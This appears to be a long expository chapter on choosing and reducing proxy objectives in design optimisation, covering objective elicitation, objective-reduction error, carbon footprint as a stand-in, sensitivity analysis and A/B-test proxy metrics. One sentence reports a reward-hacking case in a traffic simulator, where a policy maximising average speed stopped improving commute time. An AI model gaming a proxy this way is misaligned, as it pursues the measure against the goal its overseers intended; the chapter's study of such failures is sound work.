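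The researchers also sorted each master list from 2008 into four categories. In the study of full-time business students, participants wrote an average of 2.60 objectives from the category they covered best and 0.58 from the one they covered worst. If they had covered all categories equally well, those averages would have been 1.84 and 1.36. Some of this gap would appear by chance, because ranking categories by coverage puts those that scored high by chance at the top. Still, the pattern fits what the poster buyers said about themselves and suggests that people may overlook a whole group of related objectives.

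To find out what helps, Bond and colleagues asked 295 students to list their objectives for an internship. The students wrote 6.4 on average. Each then received one of six prompts, chosen at random, to try again. Five of the prompts began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their important objectives at first and that the missing ones matter just as much.

| Prompt for the second attempt | Objectives added (average) |
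|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missed | 0.55 |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 |
| Warning, then add any more under four category headings | 3.56 |

The warning made the largest difference. Without it, only a fifth of the students added anything, apparently because the rest thought their lists were complete. Students listed more objectives when given higher targets, and they rated the additions about as important as their original entries (7.23 against 7.28).

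Category headings did not reliably work better than the warning alone. Sample objectives may even cause people to miss more of their own. In an experiment with 158 business students, those who saw four examples before they started later recognised, on average, 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who had no help. The examples may have fixed their attention on similar objectives.

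Bond and colleagues recommend that each person write a list alone, try to double its length, and only then look at categories, existing lists or other people's ideas. For public decisions, they suggest that the responsible agency collect a list from each affected group, merge the lists, and show every group how the merged list includes its objectives. A design team could do the same with the people who will build, repair and live beside what it designs.

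### How a missing objective hides a good plan

Leaving an objective off the list can keep the best option off the Pareto front. If ease of repair is not listed, for example, a part that is easy to repair may be excluded because it is slightly heavier than its rival. Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, argued that planning models usually leave out important elements, so the best plan may lie in the "inferior region", his term for the plans that some other plan beats on every objective in the model.

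Suppose a town is choosing between three plans for a sewage works. Its planners model cost and pollution but forget that the works will require demolishing homes.

| Plan | Cost ($ million) | Pollution (tonnes a day) | Homes demolished |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 40 |
| B | 14 | 3 | 30 |
| C | 15 | 4 | 2 |

Plan B is cheaper and cleaner than plan C, so the planners' Pareto front contains only A and B. C cannot rank first under any weighting of cost against pollution.

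Suppose the town would pay $1 million to avoid a tonne of daily pollution and $500,000 to save a home. The total cost to the town is then $36 million for Plan A, $32 million for Plan B and $20 million for Plan C. Plan C remains best as long as the town values a home at more than about $79,000.

These planners needed either the missing objective or some reason to look at plans that seemed slightly inferior. Better weights or a more thorough search would not have helped them. Brill therefore wanted planners to use optimisation models to generate alternatives and prompt new ideas, rather than to find a single answer.

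### Dropping indicators that seem redundant

A complete list of what matters is usually too long to optimise. Each added objective slows the search and makes the results harder to display. It also makes designs harder to compare, because with 20 objectives almost every design is better than each of the others on at least one, and so belongs to the Pareto front. Designers therefore look for indicators that duplicate one another and keep only some of them.

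The simplest method is *correlation screening*, in which the designer measures every indicator on a sample of designs and calculates the correlation between each pair. Pearson's coefficient, r, is the covariance of two indicators divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. Spearman's coefficient applies the same calculation to ranks, so it is 1 if a higher value of one indicator always comes with a higher value of the other. If a pair has a coefficient close to 1, the designer keeps the indicator that is easier to measure.

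The designer can analyse all the indicators together using *principal component analysis*, after rescaling them to have the same variance. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the indicators that varies most across the sample, when the squares of the weights add up to one. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The designer keeps only the first few components, or the indicators that contribute most to them.

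For two standardised indicators with a positive correlation r, the first principal component is proportional to their sum and accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the total variance, while the second is proportional to their difference and accounts for (1 − r)/2. If r is 0.9, the sum accounts for 95 per cent of the variance and the difference for only 5 per cent. A designer who discards the second component loses the information about how the sampled designs trade one indicator against the other.

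Neither method checks whether dropping an indicator changes which designs look best. Brockhoff and Zitzler (2009), in *Objective reduction in evolutionary multiobjective optimization*, developed a method that does, by looking for a smaller set of objectives that preserves as much as possible of which designs beat which others. Brockhoff (2009), in *Many-objective optimization and hypervolume based search*, defines δ, the error this reduction allows.

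Dropping some objectives causes an error of at most δ if any design x that is at least as good as design y on every remaining objective is never more than δ worse than y on any dropped objective. If the error is zero, the remaining objectives rank designs against each other exactly as the full set does. The sewage plan example shows how to calculate the error for each possible omission.

| Objective dropped | Comparisons the other two objectives decide | Error δ |
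|---|---|---|
| Homes | B beats C | 28 homes |
| Cost | B and C both beat A | $5 million |
| Pollution | None | 0 |

Dropping homes gives an error of 28 because B then beats C despite demolishing 28 more homes. Dropping cost gives an error of $5 million because C then beats A despite costing $5 million more. The designer must rescale errors in different units before comparing them, for example by dividing each by the range of its objective. Algorithms can then search for the smallest set of objectives that keeps the error below a chosen limit, or for the set of a chosen size with the smallest error. Brockhoff and Zitzler applied their own algorithms to standard test problems and to the design of radar waveforms.

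An error of zero means only that the town will not wrongly eliminate any of the three plans by leaving pollution out. Pollution still matters when choosing between them, because someone who considered only cost and homes could choose plan A, which pollutes most.

The calculation also covers only the designs in the sample, whereas an optimiser searches for new designs that do better on the objectives it is given. Suppose an optimiser that considers only cost and homes finds a plan that costs $9 million, demolishes one home and discharges 20 tonnes a day. This plan beats the other three on both remaining objectives, and the error of dropping pollution rises from zero to 17 tonnes.

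### The carbon footprint as a stand-in

Environmental assessment offers a large test of whether one indicator can replace many. A product's *carbon footprint* is the quantity of greenhouse gases emitted over its whole life, from the extraction of raw materials to disposal. Companies can estimate it more easily than damage from pesticides or fine particles, and they increasingly have to report it by law. It would be a convenient substitute for other indicators if products with a low carbon footprint also did little damage of other kinds.

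*Limitations of carbon footprint as indicator of environmental sustainability* (Laurent, Olsen and Hauschild, 2012) compared the carbon footprints of 3,953 products with 13 other environmental impacts. Spearman's correlation coefficient was between 0.7 and 0.8 for every impact except land use. It was above 0.94 for infrastructure and below 0.7 for energy-related products. Despite these correlations, Laurent and colleagues concluded that the carbon footprint represents the environmental burden of products poorly. Toxic emissions in particular often did not rise and fall with it.

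Heijungs, Yang and Laurent (2026), in *The uncertainty of using carbon footprint as a predictor*, returned to the same products, this time with 16 impact categories, and questioned the use of correlation itself. They objected that the correlation depends on the quantity chosen for each product. A database entry for concrete could equally describe a kilogram, a tonne or a cubic metre. Changing the quantity leaves the product itself the same but multiplies all of its impacts by the same number, which moves its point on the graph. In their illustration, four products show a weak correlation, but multiplying the quantity of one of them by ten raises Pearson's coefficient to 0.99. Dividing it by ten has much the same effect.

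They propose to compare products by the ratio of one impact to another, which does not depend on quantity. For a product with carbon footprint x and another impact y, they calculate the angle θ = arctan(y/x). They then average the cosines and the sines of the angles across all products and measure how widely the angles are scattered:

V = 1 − √((mean of cos θ)² + (mean of sin θ)²).

If every product has the same ratio of the other impact to its carbon footprint, V is zero and the carbon footprint predicts the other impact perfectly. When both impacts are positive, angles spread evenly over the possible range give a V of about 0.10. Heijungs and colleagues suggest that good prediction needs a V of about 0.001. They found values from 0.016 for ozone depletion to 0.200 for one form of water pollution by nutrients, and conclude that the carbon footprint does not reliably predict any of the 16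 categories.

V has its own weakness, because it depends on the units of the two impacts. Suppose one product emits 1 kilogram of a pollutant for each kilogram of carbon dioxide and another emits 3. Their V is about 0.027. Recording the pollutant in tonnes changes the ratios to 0.001 and 0.003 and lowers V to below one millionth, although neither product has changed. A fixed threshold such as 0.001 therefore has little meaning unless the units are comparable, and V is not a reliable guide to which impacts the carbon footprint predicts best.

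Heijungs and colleagues report prediction errors, which are better evidence. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of carbon footprint and acidification, which had a Pearson correlation of 0.98. The line predicted acidification to within 10 per cent for only 12 per cent of the products, and to within 50 per cent for about half. These relative errors do not depend on the units.

The correlation can be 0.98 despite such large errors because the products differ so much in scale. Acidification scores in the database span about 18 orders of magnitude. A barge tanker, for example, scores about 20 million times as high as a megajoule of electricity. A carbon footprint is accurate enough to show that the tanker does more damage than a kilogram of potatoes. But a designer comparing two materials for the tanker may be looking for a difference of 20 per cent, which a typical error of 50 per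 cent would hide.

Steinmann and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about simple indicators in *Resource footprints are good proxies of environmental damage* (2017). They found that footprints based on resource use accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in environmental damage. This does not directly contradict the carbon results, because the indicators are different. The figure also describes variation across a collection of products, so it does not show how well the same footprints would distinguish two versions of one product.

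### Why a correlation can fail under optimisation

Even an accurate correlation across existing products may not hold for the changes an optimiser makes. Suppose a family of products has masses m spread evenly between 1 and 10 tonnes. Each product also has a design choice d, such as the mix of two materials, which is spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 and has nothing to do with mass. The products have two environmental impacts:

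X = m(1 + d) and Y = m(1 − d).

Heavier products have more of both impacts, and d shifts the burden from one to the other. On average, m is 5.5, m² is 37 and d² is 0.03. The covariance of X and Y is therefore 37 × 0.97 − 5.5² = 5.64, and each impact has a variance of 37 × 1.03 − 5.5² = 7.86. The correlation is 5.64/7.86, or about 0.72, which is within the range that Laurent and colleagues found for most impacts.

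A designer who reduces X may still increase Y, even though the two impacts tend to rise together across the product family. For a product of average mass with d at zero, X and Y are both 5.5. A straight line fitted to the whole family predicts that cutting X by 30 per cent will lower Y by about 22 per cent. But if the product's mass must stay the same, the designer can lower X only by lowering d, which raises Y by the same amount.

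| Design | Mass | d | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| X minimised, mass fixed | 5.5 | −0.3 | 3.85 | 7.15 |
| X minimised, mass free | 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

With the mass fixed, X falls by 30 per cent and Y rises by 30 per cent. The correlation of 0.72 came from differences in mass, which the optimiser could not change. Among products of the same mass, the correlation is −1, and among those between 5 and 6 tonnes it is about −0.83.

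If the optimiser can also reduce the mass, both impacts fall sharply, so leaving Y out does no harm compared with the starting point. Y still ends higher than necessary, because a product with the same mass and a d of zero would have a Y of 1. How useful the correlation is therefore depends on what the optimiser can change. A lorry that must carry a given load or a bridge that must span a given river cannot be lightened as much as the variety of existing products suggests.

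Sampling a wider range of masses makes the problem harder to see. If the masses were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 18 orders of magnitude, the correlation between the logarithms of X and Y would be above 0.999, even though the effect of d would be exactly the same as before.

Principal component analysis is no better at detecting the problem. In the original family, the sum of the two impacts accounts for 86 per cent of the variance and their difference for 14 per cent. With the mass fixed, lowering d changes only the difference, the component a designer would be inclined to discard.

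Brockhoff and Zitzler's approach does much better here. A 10-tonne product with d at −0.3 has an X of 7 and a Y of 13. A product of about 5.4 tonnes with d at 0.3 also has an X of 7, but its Y is only 3.8. A designer who keeps only X would rate the two as equally good, although their Y values differ by 9.2, which is 75 per cent of the full range of Y. A designer who calculated δ from a large sample would therefore have a clear reason to keep Y.

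A simpler precaution is to divide both impacts by the mass before comparing them. They become 1 + d and 1 − d, which makes the conflict obvious. This is close to what Heijungs and colleagues do when they compare ratios. More generally, the designer needs to know how the indicators respond to the changes the optimiser can make, which sensitivity analysis can measure. A related failure in AI training occurred in the traffic simulator of Laidlaw and colleagues, where average speed stopped tracking commute time once a policy maximised average speed.

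### Burden shifting in optimised energy systems

Researchers can use models of national energy systems to study designs that an optimiser has produced. These models calculate which power stations, heating systems and storage to build, usually to meet demand at the lowest cost. Researchers can add *life-cycle assessment*, which estimates each technology's impacts from construction to disposal, to see what happens to impacts outside the objective. *Burden shifting* occurs when lowering one environmental impact raises another.

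*Life cycle burden-shifting in energy systems designed to minimize greenhouse gas emissions* (2019) applies this approach to the United States. The study compares the cheapest energy system with systems that meet limits on greenhouse gases. Limits in line with the Paris Agreement's 2 °C target increased up to eight other environmental impacts. Some categories of damage rose by as much as 1.64 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in cost.

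Stricter limits, in line with 1.5 °C, led to burden shifting in only three impacts. So the number of impacts that get worse need not grow as emissions fall. A tighter limit may change which technologies are worth building, and the new mix can have different side effects.

Schnidrig, Souttre and colleagues (2023), in *Between Green Hills and Green Bills*, built a similar model of Switzerland with 216 energy technologies. They designed systems that would have met the country's 2020 energy demand without nuclear power or imported energy. They minimised six quantities one at a time: cost, carbon footprint, use of fossil and nuclear energy, water scarcity, and the remaining damage to human health and to ecosystems. They then compared each result with the real system.

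In a study by Schnidrig and colleagues, minimising cost reduced the carbon footprint by 65 per cent but increased damage to ecosystems by 7 per cent. Anyone who judged the cheapest system by carbon alone would have missed that increase. Minimising the carbon footprint reduced it by 81 per cent, the other environmental indicators by between 35 and 53 per cent, and cost by 34 per cent. However, the paper elsewhere mentions slight increases in damage to health and ecosystems when carbon is minimised, which conflicts with these figures and makes the result less certain.

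If the figures are right, the carbon footprint was a fairly good proxy in this model. Part of the reason is that the baseline was the real system, which relied heavily on imported fossil fuels and cost more than any of the six optimised systems. When a baseline is that far from the best available designs, an optimiser can improve many things at once, just as optimising two attributes of the recommender system raised utility when much of its resource was unused. The American study used the cheapest system as its baseline, which leaves less room for easy improvements.

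However, the baseline does not explain everything. In the Swiss model, the system with the lowest carbon footprint also did much less damage to ecosystems than the system with the lowest cost, even though the lowest-cost system was itself an optimised design. The effect of a carbon objective depends on the technologies available and on what they replace, so the result for one country is a poor guide to another.

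Schnidrig and colleagues also generated 500 designs by minimising cost under varying limits on the environmental indicators, and calculated correlations among the results. Damage to human health and the use of fossil and nuclear energy had a correlation of 0.95, so one indicator could plausibly stand for both. The carbon footprint correlated less strongly with either. Cost and water scarcity had a correlation of −0.82, so designs that saved water tended to cost more.

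For a designer who wants to drop an indicator, correlations of this kind are more useful than those from a database of existing products, because they describe designs that an optimiser is likely to reach. But they too hold only within their sample, and Schnidrig and colleagues warn that they do not apply to energy systems in general. All 500 designs came from an optimiser that had limits on every environmental indicator, and dropping an indicator could lead it to designs outside the sample.

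## Choosing indicators by sensitivity analysis

When correlations across a sample of designs could mislead, a designer can change a design and measure the effects directly. Sensitivity analysis measures how much one quantity changes when another does. A designer can use it to find how much each attribute currently matters to true utility, which helps to decide what the proxy should include. It can also be used to find how strongly each design variable affects each indicator, which helps to predict side effects.

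The indicators that respond most to design changes are not necessarily the ones that matter most. People in an office may care about noise more than anything else, but if nothing the designer can change affects noise, optimisation won't change it either. Window size may have a large effect on heating demand in a building that gets free waste heat from a factory, but nobody there gains much from lowering that demand.

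### Which attributes matter most

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write the sensitivity of attribute i, the true utility gained per unit of resource spent on it, as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂R/∂sᵢ).

In the recommender system, utility is the sum of the attributes, so the numerator is always 1. Resource use is the sum of their squares, so the denominator is 2sᵢ. An attribute's sensitivity is therefore 1/(2sᵢ), which is highest for the attributes the system has neglected most.

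Their Theorem 3 uses this measure to choose a proxy when a designer can include only J attributes. The designer includes the J most sensitive ones, provided that each is strictly more sensitive than every attribute left out. The proxy is true utility with the omitted attributes treated as constants at their present values. Within some region around the starting state, any change by an *efficient* optimiser that raises this proxy also raises true utility. Roughly, an efficient optimiser takes from the omitted attributes only what it needs for the measured ones.

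The proof compares how much utility a unit of resource adds in each use. At (1, 1, 7, 7), moving a little of the resource from diversity to revenue loses 0.071 of utility from diversity per unit moved and gains 0.5 from revenue. These rates change as the system moves, but the resulting error grows with the square of the distance while the gain grows in proportion to it, so the gain is larger for a short enough move. The proof also assumes that utility and resource use are smooth functions, with utility concave and resource use convex, which rules out increasing returns.

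The table follows the same path as before, with revenue (A) and engagement (B) rising at the expense of diversity (C) and well-being (D).

| State (A, B, C, D) | Sensitivity of A and B | Sensitivity of C and D | Pair to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 0.5 | 0.071 | A and B |
| (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40) | 0.167 | 0.078 | A and B |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 0.1 | 0.1 | None stands out |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 0.083 | 0.134 | C and D |
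| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 0.071 | 0.5 | C and D |

The guarantee ends at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal. This is also the best feasible state.

The designers chose revenue and engagement because they were easier to measure, and at (1, 1, 7, 7) utility also happened to be most sensitive to them. If the designers had optimised diversity and well-being starting there, utility would have fallen from the first step. At (7, 7, 1, 1), the attributes to optimise under the theorem are diversity and well-being, one of which is the hardest to measure.

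In Neth's harmless case, by contrast, the measured feature is the more sensitive one in every state, so the designer never needs to replace the proxy.

### Why the optimiser must be efficient

Formally, a state is efficiently reachable if no other feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy while keeping every attribute at least as close to its starting value, and at least one closer. By Proposition 3, no choice of proxy guarantees any gain without this assumption, and against the worst possible optimiser the designer can do no better than switch it off immediately. For example, from (1, 1, 7, 7), an optimiser could raise revenue by 0.01 and cut diversity to zero. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, but its utility is 6.99 lower. An efficient optimiser would reduce diversity by only about 0.0014 for the same gain in revenue.

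The efficiency assumption excludes damage from drift. A robot that breaks a vase when an equally quick path avoids it is not efficient in this sense, so Theorem 3 covers only damage from competition for a resource. A subset proxy does not reward this kind of efficiency, so an ordinary optimiser may lack it.

### Choosing again as the state changes

Because the guarantee is local, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the designer choose the attributes again at regular intervals. By Proposition 4, utility keeps rising if the optimiser cannot leave the region of guaranteed improvement before the next choice. An optimiser with a maximum speed of ε travels at most εδ in an interval of length δ, so the designer must choose more often if the optimiser is faster.

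This procedure can stop before it reaches the best state. At (4, 4, 4, 7.21), the first three attributes each have a sensitivity of 0.125, and well-being has 0.069. A designer who can include only two attributes has no reason to prefer one pair of the first three over another. The guarantee therefore no longer applies once utility reaches 19.21, although 20 is possible.

Proposition 5 avoids the problem by putting the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy together and holding all the others constant. The optimiser then trades between an attribute that has too little of the resource and one that has too much. Starting from the stalled state, three rounds are enough:

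| Pair in the proxy | State afterwards | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4, 4, 4, 7.21) | 19.21 |
| A and D | (5.83, 4, 4, 5.83) | 19.66 |
| A and B | (5, 5, 4, 5.83) | 19.83 |
| C and D | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Utility rises under this procedure and stops rising only when all sensitivities are equal and the resource is fully used. If utility is concave and resource use is convex, utility is then at its maximum.

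Neth objects that this strategy requires the measurements that proxies are meant to avoid. The pair of attributes in the proxy changes from state to state, so the designer must be able to measure every attribute. Calculating a sensitivity requires knowing how true utility responds. It is also hard to hold the omitted attributes constant without being able to observe them. Neth is criticising Proposition 5, but the first two points apply equally to Proposition 4.

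The objection is right about the guarantees, but choosing the attributes requires only a ranking of their sensitivities. At (1, 1, 7, 7) the two groups differ by a factor of seven, so a designer whose estimates were all wrong by a factor of two would still choose correctly. Close to (5, 5, 5, 5) a small error could reverse the choice, but the wrong choice would lose little utility. A designer could form a rough ranking by asking the people affected where the next hour or the next million would do the most good.

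However, ranking attributes does not make them measurable. If well-being ranks first and nobody can measure it, the designer knows that the proxy lacks the most important attribute but still cannot add it.

### How design variables move indicators

Engineers usually use "sensitivity analysis" in a different sense, to mean finding out which design variables affect an indicator calculated by a model. This is not obvious in large models. *Multidisciplinary Engineering Models* (Birch, Liang and colleagues, 2014) studied a spreadsheet that the engineering firm Arup uses to assess plans for new urban districts. One indicator, annual carbon emissions per person, depended on 933 inputs, from the floor area of homes to the emissions from disposing of electronic equipment.

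Birch and colleagues recommend choosing the indicators of interest, extracting only the spreadsheet cells that contribute to them, and varying the inputs over realistic ranges to see which ones matter. Tracing the cells revealed problems that varying the inputs would not have shown. The spreadsheet used the same emissions figure for diesel buses and coaches, although coaches normally emit about a quarter as much. Its transport section was also not directly linked to its land-use section, because the engineers modelled transport with separate software. Because a sensitivity analysis tests only the model, someone who varied land use in the spreadsheet alone could have mistaken this missing link for evidence that land use had little effect on transport emissions.

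For models with many inputs, engineers often begin with *Morris screening*, which the statistician Max Morris introduced in 1991:

1. Pick a design at random and calculate the indicator.
2. Change one variable by a fixed step. The change in the indicator divided by the step is that variable's *elementary effect*.
3. From the new design, change the next variable, and continue until every variable has changed once.
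4. Repeat the whole procedure from several other random designs.

With d variables and r starting points, this takes r(d + 1) runs of the model, or 9,340 runs for 933 inputs and ten starting points. For each variable, the engineer then calculates the average effect, the average size of the effect ignoring its sign, and the standard deviation of the effect. If the average size is small, the variable probably has little influence. The signed average isn't enough to judge this, because a variable that raises the indicator by 3 in half the designs and lowers it by 3 in the others has an average effect of zero. A large standard deviation indicates that the effect depends on the rest of the design or on where in its range the variable lies.

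*Sobol' indices* measure influence more precisely but usually take many more runs. The first-order index of variable Xᵢ for an indicator Y is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

To calculate the index for Xᵢ, one fixes Xᵢ at some value, averages the indicator over all the other variables, and repeats this across the range of Xᵢ. The index is the variance of these averages divided by the indicator's total variance. A *total* index adds the share from interactions between Xᵢ and other variables. If the indicator is Y = X₁ + 2X₂ and both variables vary independently over equal ranges, the indices are 0.2 for X₁ and 0.8 for X₂.

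Variances have no sign, so Y = X₁ + 2X₂ and Y = X₁ − 2X₂ have the same variance-based sensitivity indices when X₁ and X₂ are independent. An engineer can learn from these indices that window size strongly affects both heating demand and daylight, but not whether changing it to improve one makes the other worse.

### Sensitivity near the best designs

Both methods describe the whole range of designs, most of which an optimiser will never choose. Spagnol, Le Riche and Da Veiga (2018), in *Global sensitivity analysis for optimization with variable selection*, show how this can mislead. Engineers often calculate Sobol' indices, fix the variables with indices close to zero, and optimise only the others. Consider minimising

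f = (x₁ − 1)² + 2(2x₂² − x₁)²,

where both variables range from −10 to 10. The first-order index is about 0.005 for x₁ and 0.99 for x₂, so x₁ seems safe to fix at the middle of its range, which is zero. The lowest value of f is then 1, at x₂ = 0. But f can reach zero, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = ±0.71. (The paper gives the best point as (1, 1), where its own formula yields 2.) The function climbs above 88,000 at the edges, mostly because of x₂, and these extreme values dominate the index. Near the minimum both variables matter, and so does their interaction.

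To correct this, Spagnol and colleagues look at which variables separate good designs from the rest. They sample many designs and mark those that satisfy the constraints and are among the best 10 per cent on the objective. For each variable, they compare its distribution among the marked designs with its distribution among all designs. The index is

p² · γ²,

where p is the share of designs marked and γ is a distance between the two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. A variable whose values are spread among the good designs just as they are among all designs has an index of zero, because knowing its value does not help to find a good design.

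They tested the index on two standard engineering problems with four variables each, fixing the variables with low indices at their values in the best design sampled. Fixing one variable in a gas pipeline problem raised the lowest cost found by only 0.06 per cent, while fixing two in a welded beam problem raised it by about 14 per cent, from 1.72 to 1.97. The number of model runs per optimisation fell from the maximum of 500 to about 50. The optimiser also became more consistent, since with all four variables free it had reached 1.72 only about half the time.

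The welded beam example shows why "negligible" variables should not be treated as irrelevant. One of them was fixed at 5.36, whereas the best known design has it at 3.47. The savings are also smaller than they seem, because the sensitivity analysis itself used 50,000 sampled designs. Each optimisation saves 450 runs, so it would take more than 110 optimisations to offset the analysis.

A variable with little effect on the objective may still have a large effect on something the objective omits. The colour of a roof hardly changes what a building costs but can change how hot the street becomes. If the designer fixes the colour, they can choose the best one for the street, and the optimiser cannot alter it by chance. An analysis of cost alone would not reveal that the colour mattered, so it is worth running the analysis on every indicator the designer can calculate, including those that will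 be left out of the proxy.

### Two studies of office buildings

Building designers often fix some variables while they optimise others, and sometimes this loses nothing. In *Evaluating the effectiveness, reliability and efficiency of a multi-objective sequential optimization approach*, Talami, Wright and Howard (2025) simulated an office with 11 design variables, aiming for low heating demand and few uncomfortable hours. They first optimised the building's shape and materials with the heating equipment and controls fixed, then optimised the equipment and controls for only the Pareto-optimal designs.

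The procedure found the same Pareto front as a search of every combination, with 91.2 per cent fewer simulations. NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm, found 73.5 per cent of the front with the same number of simulations. However, Talami and colleagues compared 24 versions of their procedure, and a designer who had not searched every combination could not be sure which version to trust. The front also covers only heating and comfort, so the first stage could discard a shape that lets in much more daylight.

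Simulating a building can take so long that researchers replace the simulation with a *surrogate*, a statistical model that imitates it. *When the implementation matters more than the algorithm* (Ambrosini, 2026) uses an office problem with 22 variables and conflicting objectives for energy demand, overheating and daylight. One physical simulation takes about seven minutes, so running 10,000 in sequence would take about seven weeks. Ambrosini trained a model to imitate a surrogate that an earlier team had published for this office.

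For daylight, the model had an R² of 0.98 on held-out data from the surrogate, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than the average. Against the physical simulations, its R² was −0.15, which is worse than predicting the average. The surrogate's values covered a much narrower range than the simulated ones. Ambrosini built the model to compare optimisers, which did not require it to match a real office, and warns against using its designs without simulating them again. Sobol' indices calculated from such a model could look precise but be wrong for the building.

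### Predicting side effects from signed gradients

A designer who wants to know whether optimising one indicator will damage another needs to keep the signs of the sensitivities. The simplest way is to calculate the gradient of every indicator at the current design. For a small step d, an indicator g changes by approximately ∇g · d, the sum of each variable's change times the matching partial derivative.

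A hypothetical office has two design variables. One makes the windows smaller, and the other leaves more of the concrete ceiling bare, which evens out the temperature and reflects light but makes the room echo. A higher score is better on all four indicators.

| Indicator | Smaller windows | More bare ceiling | Change after a unit step up the energy gradient | Sobol' index of window size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
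| Energy saving | 2 | 1 | +2.24 | 0.8 |
| Daylight | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.12 | 0.9 |
| Acoustic comfort | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Carbon saving | 1 | 0.5 | +1.12 | 0.8 |

The energy gradient (2, 1) has length √5 ≈ 2.24, so a step of length 1 in its direction is about (0.89, 0.45). This step changes daylight by −1.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.45 ≈ −1.12. Maximising energy saving will therefore make the office darker, so daylight needs a *guardrail*, meaning that the designer watches or bounds it without optimising it.

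Carbon saving is redundant for now. Its gradient is exactly half the energy gradient, so every small step changes carbon saving by half as much as it changes energy.

The last column gives the Sobol' indices that would result if these gradients held over the whole design range and the two variables varied independently over equal ranges. Daylight and energy saving have similar indices because window size accounts for most of the variation in both, but the gradients show that the two objectives conflict.

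Acoustic comfort does not change on this step, but a different step can reduce it. If the designer forbids any loss of daylight, the best unit step becomes (0.32, 0.95), which relies mainly on the ceiling. Energy saving then rises by 1.58 and acoustic comfort falls by 0.79, so protecting daylight has moved the damage to acoustic comfort. No small step can raise energy saving without lowering daylight or acoustic comfort. If a and b are the changes in the two variables, daylight is protected only when b is at least 3a, and acoustic comfort only when b is at most a/2. Both conditions can hold only if neither a nor b is positive, and then energy saving cannot rise.

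The zero for acoustic comfort also depends on the units. If the designer measured the bare ceiling in units twice as large, the figures in its column would double, the steepest direction for energy would change, and a unit step in the new direction would lower acoustic comfort by 1.06. A sensible precaution is to scale each variable by its realistic range and to use the same scaling as the optimiser.

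Even with suitable units, the predictions hold only near the current design. Once the windows reach their minimum size, the optimiser can change only the ceiling. Each further unit of bare concrete then raises daylight by 0.5 and lowers acoustic comfort by 1, so the guardrail is needed on acoustic comfort rather than daylight. Smaller windows also require more electric lighting, which may eventually cancel the energy saving and reverse the sign of that gradient. The designer therefore has to recalculate the table as the design changes, for much the same reason that Proposition 4 requires choosing the attributes again.

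### Metrics for online experiments

Companies that run websites also have to choose an indicator that responds to changes and moves in the right direction. They test a change to the product with an A/B test, which shows it to a random group of users and compares them with a group that does not see it. The company's *north star* metric, the one it ultimately cares about, might be revenue over a year or the number of people who remain active. According to *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024), many tests show no significant change in the north star, partly because it is not sensitive enough. In this field, a sensitive metric is one that often shows a statistically significant effect, regardless of how much the change is worth.

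Clicks respond quickly, but a change that raises clicks can still harm the business. People who click more also tend to buy more, but *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) describes the usual worry that a clickbait headline can increase clicks while reducing purchases.

Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, measured the sensitivity and direction of 70 metrics in over 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. They defined sensitivity as the share of experiments in which a metric changed significantly, and direction as the correlation between a metric's short-term change and the long-term change in the north star metric. More sensitive metrics tended to have weaker correlations. The short-term north star was the least sensitive and had the strongest correlation with its own long-term value.

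They combined several metrics into a weighted sum and computed the Pareto front of sensitivity and correlation. The combinations that favoured correlation relied on the north star itself, while those that favoured sensitivity relied on metrics of specific user behaviour. They then tried one of these proxies on more than 500 experiments over the next six months. It showed significant effects 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star. When the long-term north star changed significantly, the proxy detected a change 72 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for the short-term north star. The proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction to the long-term north star in these experiments, and did so in less than 1 per cent of experiments in other analyses.

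These results are good, but they have two limits. The check on direction was possible only where the north star changed significantly, which is unusual for an insensitive metric. "Long-term" meant the last seven days of a 30-day experiment, so harm that takes a year to appear would not have counted against the proxy. Zito and colleagues recalculate the weights every five to six months because the typical effects of new experiments may change.

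The best proxy also depends on the size of the experiment. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) combines sensitivity and direction in a single score. Working with 307 experiments, it adapts the proxy to the noise in each one. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) finds that when companies can observe both the proxy and the north star, they should give the proxy less weight in larger experiments. In an infinitely large experiment the proxy should get no weight, because the north star would be known exactly. A better proxy justifies running more experiments and making each one smaller.

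A proxy's correlation with the long-term outcome is an imperfect measure of whether it moves in the right direction. In an advertising dataset in *PROXIMA* (2026), a proxy had a correlation of only 0.42 with the long-term outcome but always moved in the right direction. In a video dataset, early watch time moved in the right direction overall in 97 per cent of experiments, but it could rise among less active users while falling among very active ones. A company that looked only at the overall figure would miss the harm to one group, and *PROXIMA* recommends separate guardrails for the groups in which the proxy is unreliable.

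Checking a proxy's direction is hard for the same reason Neth gives about attribute sensitivity, because the evidence has to come from the slow, noisy metric (the north star) that the proxy is supposed to replace. Provenzano examined 69 candidate proxies in 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando. Only about a tenth of the variation in the north star's measured effects was real, and the rest was sampling error. A proxy and the north star are measured on the same customers, so if one group happens to contain more keen shoppers, both metrics rise and appear to agree.

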